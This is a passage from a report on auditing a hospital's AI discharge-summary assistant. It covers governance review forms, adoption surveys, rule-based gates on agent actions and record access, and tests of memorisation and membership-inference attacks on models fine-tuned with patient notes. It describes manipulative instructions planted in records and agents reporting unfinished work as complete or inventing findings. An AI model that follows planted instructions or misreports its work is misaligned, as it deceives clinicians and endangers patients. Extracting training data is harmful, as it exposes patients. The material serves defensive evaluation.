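| Supplier uses prompts only as agreed | Business associate agreement or processor contract, covering subcontractors, retention and training | Hospital's record of what it sent; supplier's records of storage and reuse | Of little help; a model may have trained on a prompt without revealing it |
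| Retrieval stays within limits | Access policy; standard protocol; list of sources an agent may query | Documents fetched for each request | Invented patients' records, to see whether the system fetches from the wrong chart |
| Legal ground for training | Impact assessment; authorisations or board waiver; permit under the Health Data Space | List of notes in each training run | None |
| De-identified training notes | Safe Harbor procedure or expert's report; clause allowing the supplier to de-identify | Record of the removal run | Search of a sample for missed identifiers; attempts at re-identification |
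| Anonymous weights | Developer's evidence on sources, training method and risk | Who has had access to the weights | Extraction and membership-inference attacks |
| Deletion | Termination clause; certificate of destruction | Deletion records, including backups | Queries for the deleted details, which can reveal a failure but cannot prove success |

The US rules are weak on access to the supplier's records. A business associate must make its records on PHI available to HHS, but the required contract terms do not give the hospital a right to inspect them, so the hospital has to negotiate one. Article 28 of the GDPR, by contrast, requires processors to allow audits by the controller.

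The EDPB cautions that when a model passes tests against known attacks, this is evidence only that it resists those attacks. An auditor should record which attacks the testers ran and on which model version, and reopen the finding when the model changes or a stronger attack appears.

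## Reviews of plans and documents, and surveys of who carries them out

An auditor of the discharge assistant can start with documents, because the hospital should have written many of them before the tool drafted its first summary. In a planning-stage review, a committee decides whether a project may go ahead, using an intake form that states the tool's purpose, a risk rating, the name of an owner and the supplier's answers to a questionnaire. Surveys cover far more hospitals than an auditor could visit, but in much less detail, and they depend on what respondents know and choose to report.

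### How hospitals run the review

Some reviews are brief. *Implementation of large language models in electronic health records* describes a hospital whose ethics committee classified a generative tool as a practice study, which allowed live use without a formal trial protocol. The medical leadership authorised the launch. Doctors from several specialties had helped to define the uses and test the interface, and the team demonstrated the tool in a one-hour review session before it went live. A light review was defensible because use was optional and the tool left clinical responsibilities unchanged, but an hour is too short to find uncommon errors. If a tool makes a serious error in one draft out of 200, reviewers who read 20 drafts have about a 10% chance of seeing one.

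The Institute for Healthcare Improvement's *AI Governance* recommends a fuller process, in which the committee sets explicit "go/no-go thresholds" before launch and monitors the tool afterwards. The committee should also settle who controls each tool, how staff report harm and who steps in when performance falls. One of its basic tasks is to define which products count as AI that needs governing, which determines whether the committee reviews a documentation tool at all.

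### One procedure applied to the discharge assistant

The Health Sector Coordinating Council's *Third-Party AI Risk and Supply Chain Transparency Guide* (2026) contains forms that a hospital can adopt directly. The council is a coalition of private healthcare organisations that advises the US government. The guide sets out a procedure with seven phases, from justifying the project to retiring the product. It covers products from outside suppliers and excludes AI that a hospital develops itself, so a hospital would need a separate review for its own fine-tuning.

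The procedure begins with an intake form, which staff complete before the hospital signs a contract, switches on an AI feature in existing software, starts a pilot or connects patient data. For the discharge assistant, the requesting doctor might write that summaries take four days to reach family doctors and set a target of one day within six months. The stated purpose would be to draft summaries from existing notes for a doctor to correct and sign. The doctor would list adding diagnoses and recommending medicines as prohibited uses, which also helps keep the tool's intended use outside device law. The doctor would also list the data, the supplier and the model version, if known, and record whether the supplier may train on the notes. The council also expects hospitals to consider solutions without AI, such as a template that copies medicines and test results straight from the record.

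The next step is a risk tier: Low, Medium, High or Critical. In one of the council's methods, the hospital scores five dimensions from 0 to 3. A committee might score the assistant like this:

| Dimension | Score | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Harm to patients from a wrong output | 2 | A missing medicine could injure someone, though a doctor checks the draft |
| Influence on clinical decisions | 1 | The tool recommends nothing, but the next doctor relies on the summary |
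| Autonomy | 1 | A doctor signs every draft |
| Sensitivity of the data | 3 | Full notes go to an outside company |
| Risk of unequal performance | 1 | Notes may be thinner for patients who need an interpreter |

The total is 8, which puts the assistant at the top of the Medium band (5 to 8), one point below High. One of the council's triggers makes a tool Critical, whatever its score, if failure could cause severe harm or death. Read literally, this covers the assistant, because a summary that leaves out a blood thinner could lead to a fatal stroke. Yet the council's definition of Medium, in which people keep full control and review every output, also fits the assistant well. When methods conflict, the hospital should use the higher tier. Two careful committees could reach different answers, so an auditor will learn more from the written reason for the tier than from the tier itself.

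The tier determines how much evidence the committee needs. Every tool needs six basic controls, including a security and privacy review and a plan for who checks the outputs, what they verify and when. A Medium tool also needs plans for validation and monitoring, and contract terms on updates and incidents. The committee must see formal evaluation results, a bias assessment and tested fallback procedures only for High tools. The assistant scored 8 points, so it could pass this gate with only a plan to test it. The hospital has thousands of old discharges to test it on, so the committee could reasonably ask for results anyway.

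The Medium tier also relies on doctors reading the drafts, and the MHRA concluded from its sandbox trials that human review should not count as a fixed safeguard. The committee can record who will review the drafts but cannot yet determine how carefully they will read them.

The committee then decides whether to approve the request, approve it with conditions, allow only a pilot, reject it or defer it. The form has a line for the owner of each follow-up task, and the requester, the governance lead and, where relevant, a clinical owner sign it. For the assistant, a cautious choice would be a pilot on one ward, with the ward's senior doctor as clinical owner.

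The supplier also has to answer a questionnaire, for which the council provides 69 questions and suggests a shorter essential set for small organisations. The topics include training data, bias, security against attacks on the model, and other companies' models inside the product. For the assistant, the most useful answers would name the foundation model, list every subcontractor that receives notes, and explain how the supplier tests a new version. However, the supplier has an interest in the sale, and the hospital cannot verify some answers from a form. For example, the council's sample policy requires suppliers to attest that their tool's outputs do not lead to biased or discriminatory results. No supplier can know this about a ward it has never seen, so the attestation is weak evidence. A hospital could ask for the test report behind each important answer, with the model version and date,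 and repeat part of the test on its own cases.

Many of the council's suggested contract terms cover product changes, including 30 days' notice of ordinary updates, 72 hours' notice of security patches, a test environment, a right to delay or reject an update, and a way to return to the previous version. The supplier should also give at least 12 to 18 months' notice before retiring a product. A supplier that builds on another company's model may be unable to give that much notice because, as the council acknowledges, the model's owner can withdraw it. Small organisations may not get such terms. CHCANYS, which represents community health centres in New York State, lists limited power to negotiate with suppliers among its centres' constraints, along with small compliance teams and staff turnover.

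The form's main weakness is that it has fields for a baseline and a target but none for a result that would end the project. The council tells hospitals to prepare rollback procedures before launch, and Medium tools need triggers for incidents, but the hospital should add a specific stopping rule. For example, the clinical owner could be required to switch the assistant off if a monthly check of 100 drafts finds two that omit a changed medicine. The sample policy also requires a new evaluation when the technology or its use changes. An auditor can test compliance by comparing the model version on the form with the version in the logs.

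### What the main guides require a hospital to show

Joint Commission, which accredits US hospitals, issued *The Responsible Use of AI in Healthcare (RUAIH)* in September 2025 with the Coalition for Health AI, whose members include health systems, patient groups and technology companies. The coalition followed it with eight detailed playbooks on 27 May 2026. According to the Coalition for Health AI (2026), more than 150 health AI leaders contributed to the playbooks, which set baseline controls for each organisation to adapt. Among the main guides, only the National Academy of Medicine's *Generative Artificial Intelligence in Health and Medicine* (2025) is devoted to generative tools.

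| Guide | What a hospital should be able to show | Limit for the discharge assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Health Sector Coordinating Council | Intake form, risk tier, supplier's answers, contract terms, retirement plan | Excludes tools the hospital develops itself |
| Joint Commission and Coalition for Health AI | Policies, a governance body with a designated lead, supplier's test evidence, monitoring, a route for reporting safety events | High-level, with no pass marks |
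| Coalition for Health AI | Baseline controls in eight areas, including risk assessment, suppliers and training | Each hospital interprets the controls for itself |
| National Academy of Medicine | Validation on local patients with the local software; continuing monitoring and feedback from clinicians | Roles and funding for monitoring remain open |

The guides recommend most of the same paperwork but differ more on testing. Under the joint guidance, a hospital should ask suppliers how they tested a tool for its intended use, how they evaluated bias and whether they will validate it on a sample similar to the hospital's own patients. After launch, the hospital should check tools that inform clinical decisions more often than tools that only help with documentation. A discharge summary is documentation, but the next doctor bases treatment on it. The guidance also tells hospitals to consider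 how close a tool is to patient care and what could go wrong, and these factors favor frequent checks on the assistant even though it is labeled a documentation tool.

According to the National Academy of Medicine, a hospital cannot simply reuse its existing monitoring for generative AI. A predictive tool, such as one that estimates the risk of sepsis, gives a number that staff can later compare with what happened. The quality of a generated summary depends on context, so people have to review its content, and user feedback is often essential for detecting subtle changes in quality. As a precedent for local checks on this scale, the academy cites the more than 3,000 US hospitals that test the safety of their own record software every year. It also found that health professionals usually bear responsibility for decisions and the risk of harm, even where developers do the technical work.

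Joint Commission launched a voluntary certification for hospitals' AI governance shortly after CHAI's playbooks appeared, according to Healthcare Innovation's *CHAI Releases AI Governance Playbooks; Joint Commission Launches Certification*. It covers governance, data management, risk and bias, monitoring, and transparency and training. It certifies organisations and does not validate individual products, so a certified hospital could still be using a poor discharge assistant. An auditor can treat the certificate as evidence that the hospital has a process for detecting such problems.

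### Published evidence from working programmes

The guides describe what hospitals should do, but there is much less research on what they actually do. El Arab, Mustafa and colleagues (2026) examined this in *Beyond Model Development in Healthcare AI*, a scoping review of reviews, which maps a field by surveying existing review articles without calculating a combined effect. They searched four databases up to 28 February 2026. Two reviewers independently screened the articles and extracted the data, and a third settled disagreements. The review included 25 publications, ranging from systematic reviews to narrative papers on governance, and gave more weight to those with clear methods.

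The reviews consistently recommended monitoring after launch, but few contained evidence from systems in routine use. One review covered 39 sources on monitoring the performance of clinical AI. Only nine described a method tested or implemented in a clinic, and the rest were mostly opinion papers, simulations and narrative accounts. Only one of the 39 described fairness monitoring in clinical use. Another review compared 25 frameworks for introducing clinical AI. Of these, 84% covered planning, but only 24% covered improvement after launch. All the corresponding authors worked in high-income countries, so a small or poor hospital may find the advice hard to follow.

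El Arab and colleagues acknowledge that the 25 reviews partly share sources and that they did not measure the overlap, so a recommendation that appears in ten reviews may come from a few influential papers. They also did not register their protocol in advance. Their corpus includes generative AI but is mostly about clinical AI in general. The review shows that published evidence is scarce, but hospitals may be running sound programmes that nobody has written up. Even so, a hospital choosing a monitoring method has little tested experience to copy.

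Document reviews can be good at showing what is missing. El Arab and colleagues cite a review of 692 FDA summaries of safety and effectiveness data, in which only 3.6% of the approvals reported patients' race or ethnicity and 81.6% did not report age. Because of these gaps, a hospital cannot tell from the public file whether a device works worse for some patients, and has to test for itself.

### What hospitals report about adoption and testing

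Generative AI spread through US hospitals faster than they had planned. *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals* (Richwine, Everson and Nong, 2026) reports that 77% of hospitals used generative AI in 2025, compared with 32% in the 2024 survey. The 2025 figure is based on answers from 2,203 hospitals to the American Hospital Association's IT survey, which ran from April to October and had a 55% response rate. The researchers weighted the answers to represent hospitals nationally. The rise was probably smaller than these figures suggest, because the 2024 study, *Uptake of Generative AI Integrated With Electronic Health Records in US Hospitals*, concerned tools built into the patient record. The matching figure for 2025 is 61%.

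Some 34% of hospitals used AI to generate discharge summaries for patients, and 26% used it to summarise charts when patients move between care settings. Among hospitals generating discharge summaries with AI, 67% relied only on a tool from the company that supplies their record software. The supplier can add such a tool to software the hospital already owns, so a review triggered only by a proposed purchase would miss it. The Health Sector Coordinating Council's sample policy requires staff to keep embedded AI switched off until the committee has reviewed it. Committees also have a lot to review, since hospitals with any AI reported an average of 9.4 of the 16 uses the survey covered.

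Richwine and colleagues measured adoption but not testing, and the national figures on local testing concern predictive tools. Healthcare Innovation's *Researchers* reports a study of 2023 data in which 61% of the hospitals that used predictive models had evaluated them for accuracy on their own data, and 44% for bias. In the hospital association's 2024 survey, 82% of hospitals with predictive AI reported evaluating it for accuracy, 74% for bias, and 79% reported evaluating or monitoring it after launch.

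Most of the rise from 61% to 82% comes from a change in counting, because the 2024 figures include hospitals that tested only a few of their models. Counting only hospitals that tested most or all of their models gives 71% for accuracy and 57% for bias, which is still an improvement. Another 15% of respondents did not know whether their hospital evaluated accuracy, and 21% did not know about bias, although the survey went to the person who knew most about the hospital's IT.

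Responsibility is similarly spread out. In the 2024 round, 74% of hospitals with predictive AI said that more than one group was accountable for evaluating it. Hospitals most often named a dedicated committee or task force (66%), followed by department leaders (60%), while 41% named IT staff. Several groups can catch each other's mistakes, but each can also assume that another is checking. The survey doesn't show which is happening. An intake form with one named owner can show this, provided that the person still works at the hospital and knows about the role.

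In the survey, 79% of hospitals reported evaluation or monitoring after launch, but the research literature contains few working examples. A yes could mean anything from a daily dashboard to a single look at the results a month after launch, which may explain the difference. An auditor should ask for the last monitoring report and for one decision that followed from it.

### How ready staff are

Doctors have adopted AI faster than their employers have explained the rules. *U.S. Hospitals Race to Adapt as Generative AI Takes Hold* (Garewal, 2026) reports an American Medical Association survey of 1,692 doctors from January and February 2026, in which 81% used AI professionally, up from 38% in 2023. In a survey that Doximity, an online network for doctors, published in spring 2026, only 8% said that their organisation's process for deciding about AI was clear and that they understood its policies,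 according to the trade site ESG Dive. Some of the other 92% may have found the process clear or understood the policies, but not both.

Staff who do not know the rules have to manage the risks alone. According to *Workplace Policy Awareness, Training, and Supervisory Support*, a study of nurses, those who use general-purpose AI tools without a policy, training or a supervisor's support are left to judge accuracy, protect patients' information and answer for mistakes.

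The clearest measure of legal knowledge comes from Romania. *Artificial Intelligence Legislation Literacy, Governance Readiness, and Adoption Intentions in Romanian Healthcare* (Tănase, Zaharia and colleagues, 2026) tested 109 people, including doctors, nurses, managers, lawyers and IT staff, with 20 factual questions on the EU AI Act, the GDPR, device law and national rules. The average score was 11.2. About 70% were familiar with the GDPR but only 26% with the AI Act, and 38% had received AI-related training.

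In the Romanian survey, people with AI training had about twice the odds of a strong intention to use AI, after adjustment for other factors. The plausible range runs from almost no difference to more than four times the odds, and people who already like AI may be more likely to seek training. Participants were recruited by availability within quotas for each role, so the percentages do not represent Romanian healthcare as a whole. The survey also covered AI in general. It improves on the American surveys by testing knowledge directly as well as asking for opinions. A hospital could do the same on the ward by asking ten doctors who owns the discharge assistant, what it must not be used for and where to report a wrong draft, then checking their answers against the form.

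## Controlled tests of checks on agent planning and record retrieval

The intake form for the discharge assistant prohibits it from adding diagnoses or recommending medicines, but the form does not control the software, and a doctor on the ward may never have seen it. Enforcing the prohibition while the tool is running requires code that can stop a step before it takes effect. Researchers have started to test such checks, mostly on simulated patients or old records. How well a check works depends heavily on where it is placed in the system and on who wrote the information it uses.

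### A check inside a running system

Suppose the agent version of the assistant is working on the retired vet's discharge and proposes three steps: fetch her latest kidney results, search her psychiatric notes from 1998, and order a repeat blood test. If the only safeguard is an instruction in the prompt, nothing outside the model makes it comply. In a stronger design, the model can only propose steps, and a separate program checks each one against written rules. The program allows the kidney results, refuses the psychiatric notes and refers the blood test to the doctor. It contains no language model, so the same proposal under the same rules always gets the same decision.

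The program also has to identify the user the agent is working for. If the agent inherits the access rights of the doctor who started it, it can open only the records that doctor could open. An agent with its own login to every chart could show the doctor the record of a patient on another ward whom the doctor isn't treating. A fixed list of sources for each task narrows access further and supports compliance with HIPAA's minimum-necessary rule. Records can also contain instructions meant to manipulate the model, which is another reason to keep the rules that decide what is allowed outside it.

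After retrieval, a citation check tests whether each statement in the draft links to a document and whether that document supports it. A reviewer can reconstruct the answer if the log records each verdict and the version of the rules along with the usual sources and draft.

### Two designs and how far their tests went

*FastOMOP* describes a system that lets researchers question a health database in plain English, for instance to count the patients with diabetes who take metformin. Language-model agents turn the question into a database query. Safety rules run in a separate process between the agents and the database, so an agent cannot switch them off even if it makes a mistake or is manipulated. The rules allow only operations on a permitted list and always block dangerous ones. Each institution can adjust the rules in configuration files, and the system records every step from question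 to answer.

The team sent the system 20 forbidden requests, such as deleting a table or listing every patient's name and social security number, and 20 questions unrelated to the database. It stopped all 40. The result is encouraging, but the sample is small. Even rules that let through 14% of forbidden requests would block all 20 about one time in twenty. The requests were also blunt, and the team calls for larger tests with more varied attacks.

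The rules block forbidden queries, but a permitted query can still return a wrong count. The system answered 94% of questions correctly on synthetic records, 86.5% on records from an NHS trust in Lancashire and 84% on MIMIC-IV, a US research database of hospital records. Accuracy fell to 40% on questions that combined three or more clinical concepts. The team concludes that the reliability gap comes from the architecture and not the model's capability. That is persuasive for forbidden actions but not for accuracy, since the team traced the failures on complex questions partly to the limited amount of text its model and hardware could handle.

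*ClinGuard* deals with actions, such as sending a referral to a nursing home. Its checker consists mostly of fixed rules and sends each proposal through five gates in order:

1. Is the step within scope, and does the user have permission for it?
2. Does every claim point to a source?
3. Does the step follow the care pathway and the hospital's policies?
4. Is the proposal complete and consistent?
5. How risky is it, and which named person is accountable?

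The sequence stops at the first failure. The checker then returns the step for revision, or vetoes it and escalates it to a person. It evaluates each proposal against a time-stamped snapshot of the record, so a reviewer can tell what information was available then. Every log entry includes a cryptographic fingerprint of the previous one, which exposes later edits. A privileged insider could still replace the whole log, so the design also requires outside copies of the latest fingerprint. The checker authorises nothing if it cannot write to the log.

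To test the gates, the team took frozen proposals for 200 synthetic patients and 100 MIMIC-IV patients and planted five faults in each: a missing prerequisite, an invented policy number, a skipped checkpoint, an outdated snapshot, and unfinished work reported as complete. The gates caught 91.1% of the faults in the synthetic set and 87.4% in the MIMIC-IV set. In the synthetic set, they caught 99–100% of each kind of fault except missing prerequisites, where they caught only 56.5%. That rate was lower because the unaltered proposals already lacked required documents, and the scoring did not count a check that fired on both versions. The checks added about a tenth of a second to transactions that took around 25 seconds.

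The team derived the faults from the gates' own rules, so the test shows that the rules trigger as written, but not that they cover the errors a hospital would encounter. No proposal passed all five gates, partly because the records lacked required forms, so the test does not show how easily sound proposals would pass.

| Design | Tested | Proposed, or built but not used in care |
|---|---|---|
| *FastOMOP* | Blocking of forbidden and irrelevant requests; accuracy of database queries with two models | Agents that define patient groups, design studies or run statistics |
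| *ClinGuard* | Gates, log and speed on synthetic and past records, with one model and one task (nursing-home placement) | Sending orders or referrals through a commercial record system; five other tasks; automatic cuts in an agent's autonomy; a randomised trial at Duke Health |

### Which records a request may reach

Hospitals usually control access by role, but a role alone is too broad because it would let any doctor read any patient's chart. *Privacy Conductor* (Thornton, Pritom and colleagues, 2026) also requires that the patient be assigned to that doctor on the hospital's list. Its gate sits between the model and the document store and checks only the document's label, the requester's role and the assignment list. Because the gate ignores the wording of the request, rephrasing it cannot widen access.

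The test paired 24 fictional requesters with 105 synthetic documents in all 2,520 combinations. The access gate matched the written policy each time, including 367 cases in which the requester had the right role but the wrong patient. This tests whether the code is correct, and simple code should pass. In a real hospital, errors would more likely come from a mislabelled document or an outdated assignment list. A strict list would also lock out a doctor covering from another ward at night, so a hospital would need an emergency override that records the reason.

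Labelling thousands of documents by hand is slow, so a hospital may want to use a language model instead. Thornton and colleagues tested six models in seven configurations. The models put 78–86% of documents in the right sensitivity category, but in the worst case they reproduced the list of permitted roles for only 23%. Part of that gap may reflect reasonable disagreement with the team's labels. However, when a model labelled the same documents five times with an identical request, between 13 and 124 access decisions changed, a result that does not depend on the team's labels.

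In 214 cases drawn from HIPAA court rulings, the best configuration was right 87.8% of the time but permitted 11 of the 20 prohibited disclosures. Its overall score was still high because prohibited disclosures made up less than a tenth of the cases. Asking the model to apply the rules directly is no safer. *Role-Conditioned Refusals* (2025) cites an earlier benchmark in which even GPT-4.1 struggled when several access rules interacted. Newer models would probably do better, but a person still has to decide who ought to see a record.

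An agent may also have permission to read records it does not need. *PrivacyPeek* (2026) classifies the ways agents collect too much data. They open irrelevant files, fetch records from outside the relevant period, request every field about a patient when the task needs two laboratory values, or open a file despite an explicit confidentiality warning. The testers then cut off the agent's access to its tools and question it to see whether it reveals the data it collected. An agent that refuses every task would get a perfect privacy score, so a fair test must also measure completed work.

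None of these controls catches an agent searching the wrong type of record. In an example from *FHIR-AgentBench* (2025), testers asked an agent how many times a patient had a recorded ostomy output, the fluid that drains through a surgical opening. The agent searched the procedure records, but the system stores these measurements as observations. It found no match and answered 0, when the correct answer was 68. The agent broke no access rule, and its log would accurately show a search that returned nothing. A test on charts with known contents would expose the error.

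### Rules written into the prompt

Many hospitals will start with the cheaper option of writing their procedures into the model's instructions. In *When Agent Governance Helps*, Johnson and Naimi (2026) tested this by placing an operating procedure of about 5,200 characters before each task and keeping everything else the same. The procedure covered how to plan, what to verify and which decisions to leave to people.

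The tasks came from *χ-Bench* (Chen, Metelski and colleagues, 2026), which simulates 20 healthcare applications and includes 50 simulated patients and a handbook of 1,290 documents. Its 75 tasks cover three areas, with 25 in each. In prior authorisation, the agent asks an insurer to approve a treatment. In utilisation management, it handles such a request on the insurer's side. In care management, it contacts a patient and writes a care plan. A task counts as a success only if every required check passes, and the best agent in the original tests succeeded on 28% of them.

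The table gives success rates without and with the procedure. Where Johnson and Naimi reported only a partial-credit score between 0 and 1, it gives the change in that score.

| Model | Prior authorisation | Utilisation management | Care management |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 24% to 40% | 8% to 16% | 40% to 56%, with the first figure from the public leaderboard |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 12% to 32% | Score down 0.248 | No usable result |
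| Kimi 2.7-code | 12% to 32% | Score down 0.021 | Score down 0.188 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 28% to 28% | 20% to 32%, within the noise | 6 of 24 tasks to 2 of 24 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 20% to 16% | Not reported | Not reported |

The gain in prior authorisation appeared on three models from three companies, so it is unlikely to be pure chance. But each figure comes from 25 tasks with one attempt per task, so the rise from 24% to 40% means four more successes. A second run of Opus 4.8 with the procedure reached 32% instead of 40%, although it again gained 16 points over its own baseline. The procedure barely changed the prior authorisation results of GPT-5.6 Sol or Fable 5. Outside prior authorisation, it often had no effect or made results worse.

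One cause was the wording of the procedure, which told the agent to "drive the case to its correct terminal status" and so led it to submit requests it should not have submitted. Johnson and Naimi rewrote that paragraph so that denying, gathering more evidence and escalating also counted as finished work. The task that had been hardest to fix then went from no credit to full marks. When a tool wrongly recommended submission, one model overrode it every time and another followed it every time, so the same text affected the two models differently.

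Smaller models had trouble with the length of the full procedure. A 35-billion-parameter model from Alibaba completed two of 20 tasks without the procedure, one with it, and four when given instead a single sentence telling the model to reread every saved change. These differences are too small to be statistically reliable.

A checklist specific to each case did much better than the general procedure. With the checklist, the general procedure and some general decision rules, Opus 4.8 scored 68% in prior authorisation on a single attempt, and 48% when the case-specific facts were removed. The newer Opus 5 scored 72% with the same approach. Scores might be lower on new cases, because Johnson and Naimi had refined the facts on the same 25 tasks the models were tested on.

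The main lesson for hospitals is that the benefit of a procedure in the prompt is specific to the model and task. A hospital that moved from Opus 4.8 to GPT-5.6 Sol could lose that benefit even if it kept the wording unchanged. It should therefore test each new model with and without the procedure and delete the parts that no longer help. Prohibitions that protect patients are better enforced by an outside program, because its verdict does not depend on how a model responds to its instructions.

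The study does not test that alternative. It covered eight of the framework's 26 components in full and four in part, all through the prompt, and left out enforced rules and human approval. It also measured completed tasks rather than harm avoided. *ClinGuard* aims to keep its rules unchanged when a hospital replaces the model, but the team has not yet tried a second model.

### Agents that check one another

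Another approach gives several agents the roles of different specialists and lets them discuss a case until they agree. Zhu, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing medical multi-agent AI reveals risks of false consensus*, examined six such designs on 2,400 test cases each, drawn from sets of medical questions, some with images. Discussion improved accuracy in some combinations, but many scored below a single model when that model was already strong.

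To find out what happened during the discussions, the researchers sampled 3,600 logs, studied 720 closely and defined ten types of failure. Two clinicians then labelled 360 further logs and found no new type. A model used as an auditor checked all 14,400 runs.

| Failure | Share of cases |
|---|---|
| Agents repeat their first view without rechecking the source | 98.4% |
| A "specialist" contributes no specialist reasoning | 42.7% |
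| The final answer follows a role's authority and not the evidence | 28.8% |
| The system contradicts its own earlier answer | 18.5% of cases with several rounds |
| An agent reports a finding that is not in the case | 16.6% |
| The summary ignores incompatible reasoning | 5.5% |
| The majority overrides a correct minority | 5.1% |

In one case, three agents chose the same answer using incompatible rules for staging cancer in the lymph nodes, and the agent that wrote the summary described the conflict as a difference in terminology. A doctor who saw only the unanimous answer would have had no reason to doubt it.

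The rates are probably somewhat too high. Medical experts rejected 48 of the 200 alarms they reviewed from the auditor, and found six failures among 200 cases it had passed. The 98.4% figure should also be interpreted cautiously, because an agent that repeats a correct view does no harm. Deference to authority rose from 35% at the first summary to 69% at the third, though later rounds may contain harder cases. Even with these caveats, agreement among agents is weak evidence that any of them checked the record. The audit did not include systems connected to patient records.

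*TumorBoard* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system with built-in checks that advises on brain tumours. Specialist agents must attach evidence to each claim in a shared ledger, and a critic agent looks for contradictions. A "safety governor" then releases, qualifies, defers or blocks each recommendation, and the agent that writes the final note cannot override a block. Treatment advice needs a current guideline, complete prerequisites and a monitoring plan.

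The full system gave harmful recommendations in 3.9% of 360 test cases (about 14). Removing only the governor raised the rate to 11.7% (about 42 cases). The quality score for the system's decisions hardly changed (0.772 with the governor, 0.776 without). However, the governor increased false deferrals, cases that the system passed to a person unnecessarily, by 4.3 percentage points. For advice on brain tumours, the reduction in harmful recommendations seems to justify the extra referrals, provided they do not lead doctors to approve referred cases without checking them properly.

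The size of the benefit is less certain than these figures suggest. Another version tested, the "typed council", was also described as lacking only the governor, but it gave harmful recommendations in 6.8% of cases. Compared with that version, the governor prevented about three harmful recommendations per 100 cases, not eight. Liu and colleagues do not explain the difference or name the underlying model, so the test is hard to repeat.

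When the team deliberately replaced a current guideline with an older version, harmful recommendations rose from 3.9% to 7.2%, and when it deleted a decisive finding, they rose to 5.8%. The governor therefore limited the damage from outdated or missing information but did not remove it. On a scale from 0 to 1 for whether the evidence supported the claims, the full system scored 0.914, compared with 0.781 for a single agent with retrieval, though some claims still cited sources that did not support them.

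*Retrieval-Augmented Guardrails for AI-Drafted Patient-Portal Messages* (2025) describes an automated tool that checks AI-drafted replies to patients for errors. In a test on 1,570 drafts, giving the checker retrieved context reduced the number it flagged from 350 to 307. The researchers attribute the drop to fewer false alarms, in line with their earlier results. The count alone does not confirm this explanation, because a checker that misses more errors also flags fewer messages.

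### From a simulator to a ward

Simulated tasks are good for comparing designs, because testers know the right answer and can change one part at a time. Testers can also add faults that nobody would plant in a live record. A hospital can use these tasks to learn whether a rule fires when it should, and roughly how much time and how many unnecessary referrals a safeguard adds.

Simulations are a poor guide to how often a problem will occur at a given hospital, because hospitals store the same fact in different fields. A rule that requires a form will block everything if the form sits in a separate system. Simulations also leave out staff behaviour. None of those described here measured whether a tired doctor reads an escalated order or dismisses it unread, and *ClinGuard* recognises that poorly specified pathways could flood staff with alerts.

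Simulators also have faults. In the care-management tasks, Johnson and Naimi found that a simulated patient who was supposed to refuse help sometimes agreed, which changed whether the agent passed. The supplier had also retired the model that simulated the patients, so the researchers had to switch to its successor, and scores from before and after were not strictly comparable. A hospital that builds its own test on a supplier's model could face the same problem.

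*ClinGuard* recommends that a hospital adopting the system take three steps before giving it any authority to act. The hospital first checks which of the required facts its record system reliably contains, then adapts the rules and access rights. Finally, it replays a fixed set of its own past cases to measure errors caught, false alarms and delay. The hospital with the discharge assistant could use last year's discharges for this test.

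## Experiments on patient data and safety behaviour in fine-tuned models

Access gates control which documents reach a model for each request, but not what the model learned in training. If the fictional hospital fine-tunes its discharge assistant on 50,000 old notes, including those about the retired vet, the model's weights may retain some of her details, and someone who can query the model may be able to extract them without opening her chart. Fine-tuning can also weaken behaviour the supplier built in, such as refusing dangerous requests.

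### How researchers measure a leak

Memorisation means that a model retains training records and can later reveal them. Researchers usually test for it by giving the model the opening of a training note and checking whether its continuation matches a long stretch of the real note exactly, often 30 or more tokens (words or pieces of words) in a row. A match alone is weak evidence of memorisation, because clinical notes are full of stock phrases and a model can predict some details from general medical knowledge, such as insulin for a patient with diabetes. Careful experiments therefore repeat the test on similar patients whose records were not in the training data and compare the results.

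Membership inference is a narrower test of whether someone who already holds a person's record can tell that it was in the training data. Membership can itself be sensitive, for instance if the training notes all came from an HIV clinic. The attacker computes a score, usually based on how well the model predicts the words of the record, and guesses "member" when the score passes a threshold. The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of training records the attacker correctly identifies, and the false positive rate (FPR) is the share of other records the attacker wrongly flags.

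Researchers focus on the TPR at a low FPR, usually 1%. If an attacker tests 10,000 former patients, 100 of whom were in the training data, an attack with an FPR of 10% wrongly flags 990 people. Fewer than one in ten flagged patients is then a real member, even if the attack catches all 100. At an FPR of 1%, the attack wrongly flags only 99 people, so a high TPR makes the list useful.

Average measures of an attack's success can also hide a serious leak. The most common is the AUROC, the probability that a random member (a patient in the training data) scores higher than a random non-member, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. An attack that identified 1% of members with certainty and guessed about everyone else would have an AUROC of about 0.505, although those patients would have lost their privacy completely.

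### Drawing text out of models trained on notes

In the first experiments, in 2021, researchers trained BERT, an early language model, on hospital notes and had little success recovering patients' names and conditions from it (Ronaghi, Tonekaboni and colleagues, 2026, *Clinically Grounded Privacy Evaluation of Medical LMs*). But BERT fills in missing words, whereas current models write long passages and can therefore repeat text from their training data.

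Later work found much more memorization in such models. Li, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Memorization in Large Language Models in Medicine*, fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model to suggest diagnoses, using 10,000 inpatient records from Yale New Haven Health with identifiers left in. Fine-tuning raised the accuracy of the model's first suggestion from 48.6% to 54.8% on patients it had not seen. The model also reproduced 3,192 identifiers, including 2,212 dates or ages and 901 names, when the researchers prompted it with the openings of its training records.

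The total somewhat overstates the harm, since HIPAA's Safe Harbor method allows ages under 90 and the names include those of doctors who signed reports. But it also omits sensitive details that the automatic detector was not designed to catch, such as alcohol misuse and family trauma. The researchers found 98 of these when they read 200 overlapping outputs by hand.

Copying increased sharply when the researchers supplied more of the note. When the prompt included 50 tokens of the original, 2.3% of outputs contained a 30-token match, compared with 28% when it included 500. The untuned model reached 7% with the longer prompt, so part of the copying reflects stock text.

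Stopping training early reduced memorisation but did not prevent it. In a medical version of Llama 3, diagnostic accuracy peaked after seven passes through the data, when memorisation was already well above its starting level. Three more passes raised memorisation from 7.5% to 11.6% and made the diagnoses worse. A hospital that picks the most accurate version will therefore still have a model that has memorised some of its training data.

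Most attackers do not have half of a patient's note, so Ronaghi and colleagues varied what the attacker knows. They further trained the open model Qwen3.5-9B on 378,035 identifiable notes from 26,948 patients of 192 small family practices. They then asked it to write a note for a given patient and checked whether the note revealed any of six sensitive diagnoses. They ran the same test on matched patients outside the training data to measure how much the model could infer from the prompt alone.

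| What the attacker knows | Mean AUROC for the six diagnoses | Gain over patients outside the training data |
|---|---|---|
| Age, sex, marital status, job and number of children | 0.53 | 0.00 |
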